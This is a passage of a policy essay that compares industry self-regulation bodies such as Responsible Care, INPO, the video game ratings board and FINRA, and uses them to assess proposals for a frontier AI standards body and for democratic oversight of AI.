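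From 2005, the association required every member to have outside auditors certify its management systems and to renew the certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li and colleagues found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,460 facilities. They also found that members no longer had a clear safety advantage between 1995 and 2010, possibly because other companies had caught up.

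Government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and already covered 75% by 2002, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. The auditors could also check only what the code required. A certificate showed that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the company still chose the goals. The White House accord on AI likewise leaves companies to write the standards that their auditors check.

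### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any plant could have led the government to close them all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise attributes the companies' support for INPO to their recognition that each was affected by the others' actions.

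INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported in 2011 that the system covered 104 reactors at 66 sites.

1. INPO studies the plant's records and assembles a team of about 20 people. Some are its own staff, and others are operators and engineers on loan from other companies' plants.
2. The team spends about two weeks at the plant. Its members sit in on control-room shifts, follow maintenance jobs, question workers and compare what they see with INPO's written standards.
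3. The team discusses its findings with the plant's managers, who have to say how they will correct each problem. INPO then presents the results to the company's chief executive.
4. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. At a private annual meeting, it shows the industry's chief executives how the plants compare.
5. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the rating into account when it sets the plant's premiums.

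The visitors are hard to fool because they do the same jobs at their own plants, and they can take good ideas back. Rees thought the annual meeting was especially powerful. An executive could dismiss a stranger's critical report much more easily than he could sit among his peers while they learned that his plant was one of the worst in the country.

Peer pressure sometimes fails, as it did at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years without enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. A scathing letter from INPO's president to the company's board then helped to force out the two top executives, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its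 assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that one of these disclosures led to a shutdown.

The industry's performance has improved greatly since 1979. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. By the 2000s it had fewer than one. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and have produced around 90% since the early 2000s. Output is only an indirect sign of safety, but a plant that keeps breaking down is usually both unproductive and unsafe.

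It is uncertain how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every company with a nuclear plant joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Meanwhile, the NRC tightened its rules, operators gained experience and some poorly performing plants closed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, INPO's Jeff Place gives the companies' own teams "the bulk of the credit". Rees's detailed account of how INPO pressured executives is better evidence of its influence than the trend is.

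Reviewers from the same industry can also share its blind spots. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The damage had built up over several years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

The public can't judge INPO's work directly because INPO keeps its plant reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's refusal to release INPO documents to a campaign group. Confidentiality encourages workers to speak frankly, but people who live near a plant have to rely on the NRC. INPO's job is also narrower than that of some proposed AI bodies. It has never had to decide whether the country should have nuclear power or how much radiation is acceptable, because Congress and the NRC make those decisions.

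### Age ratings for video games

The technology industry has its own example of successful self-policing. In 1993, American senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to legislate. The following year, the games industry founded the Entertainment Software Rating Board, which rates games with labels such as E (for everyone), T (for teenagers) and M (for people aged 17 and over).

To get a rating from the Entertainment Software Rating Board, a publisher describes a game's content in a questionnaire and supplies video of the most extreme scenes for trained raters to watch. The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for concealing content. Its ratings also matter because the main console makers don't allow unrated games on their machines, and most large shops won't sell them.

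The board showed its power in 2005, after players found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. The board changed the game's rating from M to Adults Only, and large retailers stopped selling it. The publisher had to produce a new version. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then investigated and reached a settlement under which the publisher could face civil penalties if it misrepresented a game's content again.

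The FTC also tested whether shops respected the ratings. It sent teenagers aged 13 to 16 into shops without their parents to try to buy M-rated games. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Year of test | Teenagers who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2006 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 13% |

At most, part of the change came from shops becoming stricter about all entertainment. In 2000, 85% of teenagers who tried to buy M-rated games succeeded, as did 85% of those who tried to buy music with a parental warning label. In the 2010–11 test, 64% could still buy the music.

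This is unusually good evidence, because a public agency, the FTC, did the checking and the industry could not choose which shops were visited. The rule was also cheap to follow, since a shop that turned away a 14-year-old lost one sale and could still sell the game to a parent. The threat of legislation weakened in June 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. But in the FTC's next results, published in 2013, 13% of teenagers were able to buy the games, the same share as before. By then the shops had trained their staff and programmed their tills to ask for identification, so they had little to gain from dropping the checks.

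The board has found it easier to keep some games away from children than to challenge profitable ways of selling to them. In 2017 it declined to treat "loot boxes", which players buy without knowing what is inside, as gambling. It later added a label to warn of in-game purchases. In 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $245 million to settle FTC charges that it had tricked players into unwanted purchases.

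### When companies keep their promises

Inspection by a public agency can also affect whether companies follow through on self-regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that had committed to self-regulation later improved their compliance with the law.

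Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments to self-regulate when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. A company under direct threat may promise whatever will end its immediate trouble, whereas regular inspection gives it a continuing reason to do the work. Facilities with a history of breaking the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-regulation worked worst for the companies that most needed to improve.

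The study was observational, so facilities that volunteered without a threat may have cared more about compliance from the start. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

### Four conditions, applied to frontier AI

Four conditions help to explain why some industry bodies work better than others.

| Condition | Responsible Care, before certification | INPO | Video game ratings |
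|---|---|---|---|
| Members share one another's fate | Partly: a disaster hurt everyone, but routine pollution attracted less attention | Yes: one accident could close every plant | Partly: one notorious game could lead to a law covering all |
| Outsiders can measure conduct | Yes for emissions, but the code set no limits | Yes for shutdowns, but plant ratings are secret | Yes: a teenager either gets the game or doesn't |
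| Sanctions hurt | Hardly: nobody was expelled | Yes: embarrassment and higher premiums | Yes: fines and lost sales |
| A public threat is credible | Weak for chemicals that the law did not restrict | Strong: the regulator can close a plant | Strong at first, weaker after 2011 |

King later gave a similar list in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* He added that effective programmes have a forum where members can negotiate new rules, which would matter a great deal in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

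AI companies share a reputation to some extent, because a disaster caused by one model could turn the public and legislators against all of them. But they compete much more directly than nuclear operators did in 1979. Most American electricity companies then had a local monopoly, so they could help one another run reactors safely without losing customers.

Universal membership is also harder to achieve in AI. A nuclear operator could hardly do without INPO, given the position of the insurer and the regulator. An AI developer abroad that lets anyone download its models needs very little from an American industry body, yet it could still cause an accident that damages every member's reputation.

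Some of what AI companies do is almost as easy to check as the sale of a video game. An inspector with access could find out whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release, or how long skilled outsiders took to get past its weapons filters. It is much harder to measure whether a model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic gave ambiguous test results as one reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026.

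An industry body might measure whatever is easiest, which can be dangerous. BP reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills after 1999, according to *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011). Investigators found that the company had concentrated on personal injuries such as slips and sprains and neglected the risk of explosions. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and another killed 11 on the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. An AI company could similarly have an excellent record of refusing harmful requests from the public while its unreleased models remained poorly secured.

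**Real sanctions.** An AI body could write fines into its membership contract, as the game ratings board does. Expulsion would matter only if someone outside the body acted on it, as console makers and shops do for games. Cloud companies could refuse to rent computers to an expelled developer, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models themselves, and a joint refusal to serve a competitor could lead to an antitrust case. Insurers and government buyers are better placed to penalize developers because they don't compete with them. When a company failed a review, insurers could charge it more and governments could refuse to buy from it.

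**A credible public threat.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every American power reactor, keeps inspectors at the sites and can order a plant to close. King and Lenox cite Rees's description of it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". No American agency has comparable power over frontier AI, so none could settle a dispute over whether to release a model, and the president opposes federal legislation. Companies do face some legal pressure from binding rules in the European Union and California.

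The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would therefore start without the support INPO had from its first day. It might still reduce failures that are expensive for the companies themselves, as Responsible Care probably did with accidents. The chemical industry's pollution record is the closer precedent for costly precautions that mainly protect other people.

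## Self-regulation under a public supervisor

Congress can back an industry body with more than the threat of a future law. It can require every company in the industry to join, and can give a public agency the power to approve, change or overturn the body's decisions. The American securities industry has worked under such supervision since the 1930s. In 2026 its main self-regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), became a popular model for governing frontier AI. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning a body that borrows from FINRA but leaves out the public supervisor.

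### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates brokerage firms, which trade securities such as shares and bonds for their customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Congress gave the SEC about $2.1 billion in 2024.

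Almost any firm that trades securities with the public must join FINRA, and its individual brokers have to register too. Until 1983 a firm could choose to have the SEC regulate it directly instead, but Congress ended that option. A brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to stop trading, whereas a chemical company that disliked Responsible Care could leave its trade association and go on making chemicals.

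The firms pay for FINRA, but the SEC requires a majority of its directors to be independent of the industry. Small, medium and large firms each elect some of the other directors, so the biggest firms can't fill all the industry seats.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep copies of the text messages they send to customers. Its staff draft a rule and file it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it, often within a few months. A minor change can take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

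FINRA's examiners then check whether firms follow the rule, visiting the riskier ones more often. If a firm has deleted its messages, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or expel it. It can also bar individual brokers from the industry for life. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If FINRA does nothing, the SEC can bring a case itself.

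The right of appeal may be constitutionally required. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to close a business without that review. An AI industry body that tried to shut down a developer on its own authority could face the same objection.

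### What FINRA and its predecessor missed

Nobody can compare FINRA's members with similar firms outside it, because hardly any exist. The same problem makes the nuclear operators' institute hard to evaluate. Much of what we know about FINRA's weaknesses comes from scandals.

In 1994, the NASD both ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares and found that for 70 of them, dealers almost never used the odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths and so on). The gap between the buying and selling price was therefore nearly always at least 25 cents, when it could have been 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them at the same quotes would lose at least $250 instead of $125.

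Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Within a day, dealers in several of the largest shares had begun using odd eighths, and the gaps fell by nearly half. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the NASD had failed to police its own market and made it spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits. Thomas notes that the SEC also pushed for more varied governing boards, with seats reserved for the public.

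Two academics uncovered the pattern, which neither the NASD nor the SEC had found. They could do so only because they had access to the quotes.

The supervisor also failed in the case of Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq. His fraud collapsed in December 2008, when his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that mostly did not exist. His brokerage was a FINRA member, but FINRA missed the fraud partly because it took place in his investment advisory business, and FINRA had authority over brokers, not advisers. The SEC did have authority over advisers. It had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and had carried out several examinations and investigations without finding the fraud. A second layer of oversight adds little protection if it accepts the same false documents as the first. FINRA set up a whistleblower office afterwards.

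Some critics think FINRA is too lenient even when it knows about a problem. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than full compliance. FINRA's largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, roughly 6% of the company's revenue the previous year, and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million. Kahn also describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, but SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

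Thomas replies that the SEC has compared this model with the alternatives and consistently judged that the model's expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. That judgement deserves some weight, but the SEC isn't neutral, because without FINRA it would have to find the money and staff to examine thousands of brokerages itself.

### Three proposals for frontier AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) followed in June. It links to his article and suggests a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published a third version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which calls for a standards body that would test models before their release. The three plans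 compare as follows.

| Proposal | Who must join | Who writes the rules | Who can overrule them | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Every AI company above set levels of, for example, computing power, revenue or research spending | The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, with new legal powers | A new federal agency | Yes. It could suspend a model, and the agency could sue if it failed to act |
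| Google | Every company that has developed a frontier model | The new organisation, working with federal experts | An existing department, such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy | Google does not propose a clear power to do so |
| Hassabis | Nobody at first; later, anyone who wants to release a frontier model in the United States | The standards body | A federal overseer he does not name | Not at first; later, a model would have to pass its tests |

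Thomas gives the clearest account of how his proposed industry body would stop a dangerous product. For example, if a model scored above a threshold on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have to run further safety tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the industry body could suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. The body could change testing methods immediately, as FINRA does with minor rules, but larger changes would need public comment and the agency's approval.

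Google would first have each developer publish a safety framework and, before releasing a materially new model, declare to the FARO that it had followed that framework. An outside auditor would check once a year whether it had. The company could correct any problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Audits against common standards would begin once the FARO had adopted some. Until then, a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

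Hassabis would have the body test the models themselves. Developers would voluntarily hand over a new model up to 30 days before release, and specialists would examine it for signs of deception and for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States, whatever its country of origin. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. These powers are much stronger than those the FARO would have, although both proposals come from the same company.

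Any such plan also has to define which models count as frontier AI. Google would start with a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, then replace it with a measure of what the model can do. Hassabis would let the standards body choose thresholds on a set of tests and revise them regularly. Testing ability makes more sense than counting operations, because an efficient developer might build a dangerous model with less computing. But an industry-funded body that sets the test thresholds would also decide which of its funders' competitors it covers.

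FINRA is an imperfect precedent because it mostly polices conduct after the fact. It doesn't approve each trade in advance, and a broker who cheats a customer can usually repay the money. Thomas points out that a catastrophe caused by AI might be irreversible, so the rules have to work before release. FINRA's experience supports compulsory membership and public supervision, but it offers little evidence about whether a private body could judge a new product correctly in 30 days.

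Thomas also expects far fewer members, perhaps a dozen compared with FINRA's 3,000. A small group is easier to watch, and he thinks a fraud like Madoff's would be harder to hide in it. But each member would have far more influence. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board, so with 12 members, an independent majority would require at least 13 independent directors. The FARO's board would have a similar problem if every developer expected a seat.

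### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis wanted the new body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). At first the prospects looked good. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, who generally opposes regulation, preferred it to direct government control. Kahn also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an AI body under the SEC.

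The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia objected, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump personally against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

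OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was already working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information published details of their plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI with no government oversight. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices, and set qualifications for auditors. Those qualifications could soon matter, because the White House accord requires each signatory to hire an auditor.

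The companies had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubted the centre had enough resources. The group had considered several well-known people for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the Commerce Department's centre. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

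Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. The plan also lacks most of the features that make FINRA more than a private association. No law would require developers to join, and no public agency would approve the rules or hear appeals against the authority's decisions. The authority could fine members only if they had agreed to this by contract, and members could resign to escape future rules.

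The companies would also have less protection from antitrust law. Because Congress wrote FINRA's role into a statute, FINRA can set common standards for rival firms without the usual antitrust risk. If three leading AI developers privately agreed to delay their next models, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal restraint on competition, even if its purpose was safety. An outside agency that approved such agreements could also check that they were about safety. The Nasdaq dealers of 1994 show that competitors can develop a custom that costs their customers money without their own regulator stopping it.

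Smaller companies already fear something similar. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Thomas thinks such rules would do little to keep out newcomers, since building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That argument is persuasive about fees and paperwork, but less so about a rule that suits the leaders' way of working, such as a ban on releasing the most capable models for download.

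Meta would probably remain outside. 李 reports that the first round of assessments was not expected to include it or many developers of open models, though the standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough. In the example of two companies deciding whether to test for three months, Meta could release its model while the members tested. Compulsory membership is meant to prevent this, but it needs a law or at least strong government backing, and a company that wants to stay out can lobby against both.

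### Objections to the supervised model

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to relying on the industry's promises to protect the public. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin argued in 2024 that without enforceable standards for everyone, some companies would cut corners and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) applied the same concern to the new proposals. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, he complained that the White House accord let companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

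Thomas replies that a supervised body would provide the enforceable standards Wheeler wants, because every leading developer would have to join and an agency could overrule them all. Hassabis can't fully give the same answer, because his system would start as voluntary. He wants to show that the tests work before anyone has to pass them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood this as a practical matter, but that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to compulsory testing. He also wanted independent audits. Wheeler's objection applies fully to the Standards Authority, which has no planned supervisor.

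The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, one of the models that Google cites, shows that voluntary standards can become binding. Its predecessor wrote voluntary standards for electricity grids. In August 2003, a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that let a federal agency make the standards binding. The first binding standards took effect in June 2007, nearly four years after the blackout. The industry had practical standards ready for the government to use, but they became binding only after a disaster.

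In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) think a body modelled on FINRA could be reasonable if its designers solve several problems. They worry that companies would fund the people who judge them, as issuers of securities pay credit-rating agencies. A board with a majority of independent directors, like FINRA's, may not be enough, since public directors can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They therefore want no AI company's money to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would carry out the evaluations.

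Hassabis argues that the body needs substantial industry funding to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale computing. Google adds that a private body could pay market salaries, which government agencies can't easily match. These are good reasons to accept industry money for testing, but much weaker reasons to let the industry fund the standards, because a committee can decide how much evidence a developer needs before release without large-scale computing. The proposal to fund testing and standards separately answers much of the companies' case, provided someone else is willing to pay for the committee.

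Nguyen and colleagues also want developers to guarantee access to their models for several years, including models they use only internally. At present a company decides on access separately for each release and can refuse it. Hassabis's 30-day review begins only when a company wants to release a model, so it could miss dangerous models that a company keeps for its own staff. Such models caused several of OpenAI's worst incidents. FINRA had a similar problem with Madoff, whose fraud took place in a part of his business that its rules did not cover.

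A testing body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its results could reveal how to misuse the models. Nguyen and colleagues want rules for sharing results in place before the first sensitive finding. Ratings would be public, details would go confidentially to the developer, and classified information would go to a small group in government. Google accepts part of this and proposes that the FARO's staff could hold security clearances.

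The hardest problem they raise is that the science of testing frontier AI is unsettled. Existing tests go out of date, and a model may change after it passes. Hassabis proposes revising the tests, perhaps every three months, and eventually writing secret ones so that developers can't train their models to pass them. This would help with obsolete or leaked tests, but it would not show that a model with a good score is safe. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and to describe early results as provisional. Their approach better reflects the state of the science, but it has the same weakness as Responsible Care's certificates unless the required processes include demanding tests.

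Gregory Gondwe, who studies journalism and AI, asks who decides what such a body should address. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), he notes that Google wants a special regulator for dramatic threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would leave chatbots and automated decisions largely to existing laws. Those laws usually require a particular act, an injured person and someone responsible. They may offer little to a local newspaper that gradually loses readers because chatbots summarise its reporting, or to a worker whose shifts, pay and dismissal depend on several pieces of software.

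Google replies that everyday products pose different problems, and that anything illegal without AI is also illegal with it. Thomas likewise limits his industry body to catastrophic risks, and says it wouldn't deal with job losses or copyright. A narrow scope makes sense for a body of technical specialists, who have no special authority to decide how much disruption workers should accept. But it leaves open Gondwe's question about everyday harms, and a company that profits from everyday products shouldn't settle that question.

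Gondwe also worries that the FARO's board would weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", in Google's words, and could come to see a company's release schedule as a national interest. He proposes a majority of public-interest directors, funding required by law, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies, and published summaries of audits. Google would keep the full audit reports confidential to protect trade secrets and prevent the misuse of security findings. The two sides could compromise, since Gondwe accepts narrow exceptions for both purposes. The odd-eighths scandal is a strong argument for publishing as much as possible, because outsiders could discover the regulator's failure only by studying the data themselves.

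Other countries have a similar complaint. Google hopes that foreign governments will automatically accept models the FARO has verified. Gondwe objects that countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia would then have to accept standards they had little part in writing, and that might ignore problems such as poor performance in local languages. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups from the start. Kahn points out that even if every country accepted the FARO's verification, a government could still build a dangerous model for its own military without seeking permission to sell it.

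### Competing private regulators

FINRA has no rival, so a brokerage can't shop around for a friendlier regulator. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, see an advantage in letting AI companies choose. They propose that governments license several private regulators and require each company to buy the services of one. The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Each regulator would work out how to achieve them, and would lose its licence if it failed.

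Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that joined a government-approved private body and followed its rules would be protected from certain lawsuits over harm that other people caused with the developer's models. If the body proved careless, the government could withdraw its approval, and every member would lose this protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to choose a strict body and to watch its other members.

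California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, takes a similar approach. As Thomas described it in April 2026, when it was still pending, a state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organizations". AI companies could volunteer for verification and receive legal benefits in return, but they would have no direct role in writing the standards. Thomas considers this a weakness because outsiders may lack the necessary knowledge, though critics of industry influence would welcome it.

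Competition between private regulators could improve oversight if the government can measure the result it wants. For example, the government might require a developer's weapons filters to withstand 500 hours of attack by skilled testers, and inspectors might be able to check this reliably. One regulator might charge $80 million a year to test a developer's models, while a rival builds automated tools that do the job equally well for $40 million. Developers would switch to the rival, and the public would get the same protection for half the price. A single regulator would have less reason to invent those tools.

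If the government can't measure the result, the cheaper regulator may be the more lenient one. Suppose a strict regulator's requirements cost a developer $80 million a year and a lenient regulator's cost $20 million, and both provide the same legal benefits. The developer saves $60 million a year by choosing the lenient one. The strict regulator then has to relax its requirements or lose its clients.

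The threat of losing a licence can reverse this. If withdrawal would cost each of the lenient regulator's clients $500 million, and the strict regulator is in no danger, the strict one becomes cheaper once the chance of withdrawal exceeds 12% a year, because the expected loss is then greater than the $60 million saved by choosing the lenient one. The government can make the chance that high only if it can recognise lax testing. Thomas argues that it would have to run its own tests to do so, which would duplicate the work it had hoped to leave to others.

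The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence also has to be believable. If one regulator had certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would disrupt the whole industry, so officials might hesitate. If it had only one or two members, revocation would be easy, but few other companies would have a reason to put pressure on a careless member. Thomas would set a minimum number of members for each regulator. That would strengthen peer pressure, but with perhaps a dozen frontier developers, it would leave room for only two or three regulators.

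Legal protection can also weaken a company's reason to test its products. In the example of the two companies, a developer tested voluntarily once it expected its failures to cost it more than $400 million, and a shield against lawsuits reduces that cost. The bargain makes the public safer only if the private regulator demands more care than the threat of lawsuits would have produced. A lenient regulator that can grant this protection could leave people worse off than having no regulator.

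Credit ratings offer some evidence about how such competition works. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), studied the growth of a third major agency, Fitch, alongside Moody's and Standard & Poor's. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. The study can't rule out every other cause, and AI regulators would face a licensing authority that might correct them. But defaults are much easier to count than catastrophes that a safety test may have prevented, so a government that licensed AI regulators would find it harder to notice slipping standards.

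## Representative institutions and the right to decide

A government that licenses private regulators still has to choose the results they must achieve. A stricter limit on accidents, for example, may delay self-driving cars that would help people who can't drive. Hadfield and Clark leave that choice to government, and argue that heavy reliance on self-regulation fails to hold companies to democratic demands. The usual argument for leaving the choice to government is that it has the right to decide, whether or not it would choose best.

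### The argument from public mandate

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Choices about a technology distribute benefits and harms among people who disagree about what matters.
2. Nobody may settle such a choice for other people merely because they know more about the technology or own it.
3. Therefore, a process that answers to the people affected should settle it.

The court software illustrates the first premise, because the choice between measures of fairness affects who goes to jail. Surgery illustrates the second, since the patient decides whether to have an operation even though the surgeon knows much better how often it fails. Ownership has similar limits. A factory owner may decide what to make but not how much smoke the neighbours should breathe.

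The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises, because in the surgeon's case the patient decides alone, without a vote in parliament. When people can each choose for themselves, the argument gives the public no reason to choose for them. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation system can ignore it, but a defendant can't choose the court's software, and nobody can opt out of an epidemic that a chatbot helped a terrorist to start. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that everyone has to live with the same answer, and it applies only to decisions for which this is true.

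Those decisions would normally go through a representative institution, meaning a body that decides on the public's behalf because the public elected it, it answers to elected officials, or its members were chosen to reflect the population. Markets also respond to the public, but they give the most influence to whoever spends the most, and the defendant isn't the software company's customer.

People often call this "democratising AI", a phrase with several other meanings. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance. This section is only about governance. A company that gives everyone free access to a model has democratised its use without giving anyone a say in its rules.

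### Ferretti's three claims

In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, the philosopher Thomas Ferretti builds on an idea from John Rawls and Samuel Scheffler that a society can divide its moral labour. Public institutions keep the society just, which leaves people and companies free to pursue their own aims as long as they follow the rules. Ferretti makes three claims about what this division requires.

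- **Democratic validation.** A legitimate democratic process should approve the principles. Ferretti's example is Facebook's automated moderation. People disagree about which posts are harmful, so a company that removes the disputed ones is deciding what millions of people may say.
- **Stable compliance.** Companies should keep to the principles reliably, for instance in protecting privacy. A government can compel them, whereas a company that sets its own rules can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.
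- **Efficient implementation.** Somebody has to gather information and coordinate everyone's efforts. If AI puts many people out of work, no single employer can organise the response.

Ferretti concludes that government regulation is in many cases the best instrument "in principle (if not yet in practice)". The qualification matters most for efficiency, since AI companies hold much of the information a government would need. An industry body under a public supervisor might also achieve stable compliance and good coordination, but it could not provide democratic validation by itself. The claim about democratic validation is therefore the main difference between Ferretti's position and the proposals modelled on FINRA.

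Often there is no adequate law to obey. In Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, Ferretti argues that companies should then first try to improve public institutions, by supporting the rapid adoption of binding law and giving legislators the information they need to write it. When that isn't possible, self-regulation is permissible as a second-best strategy. On this view, a company has its priorities backwards if it publishes an admirable safety framework while lobbying against a law that would require every company to publish one.

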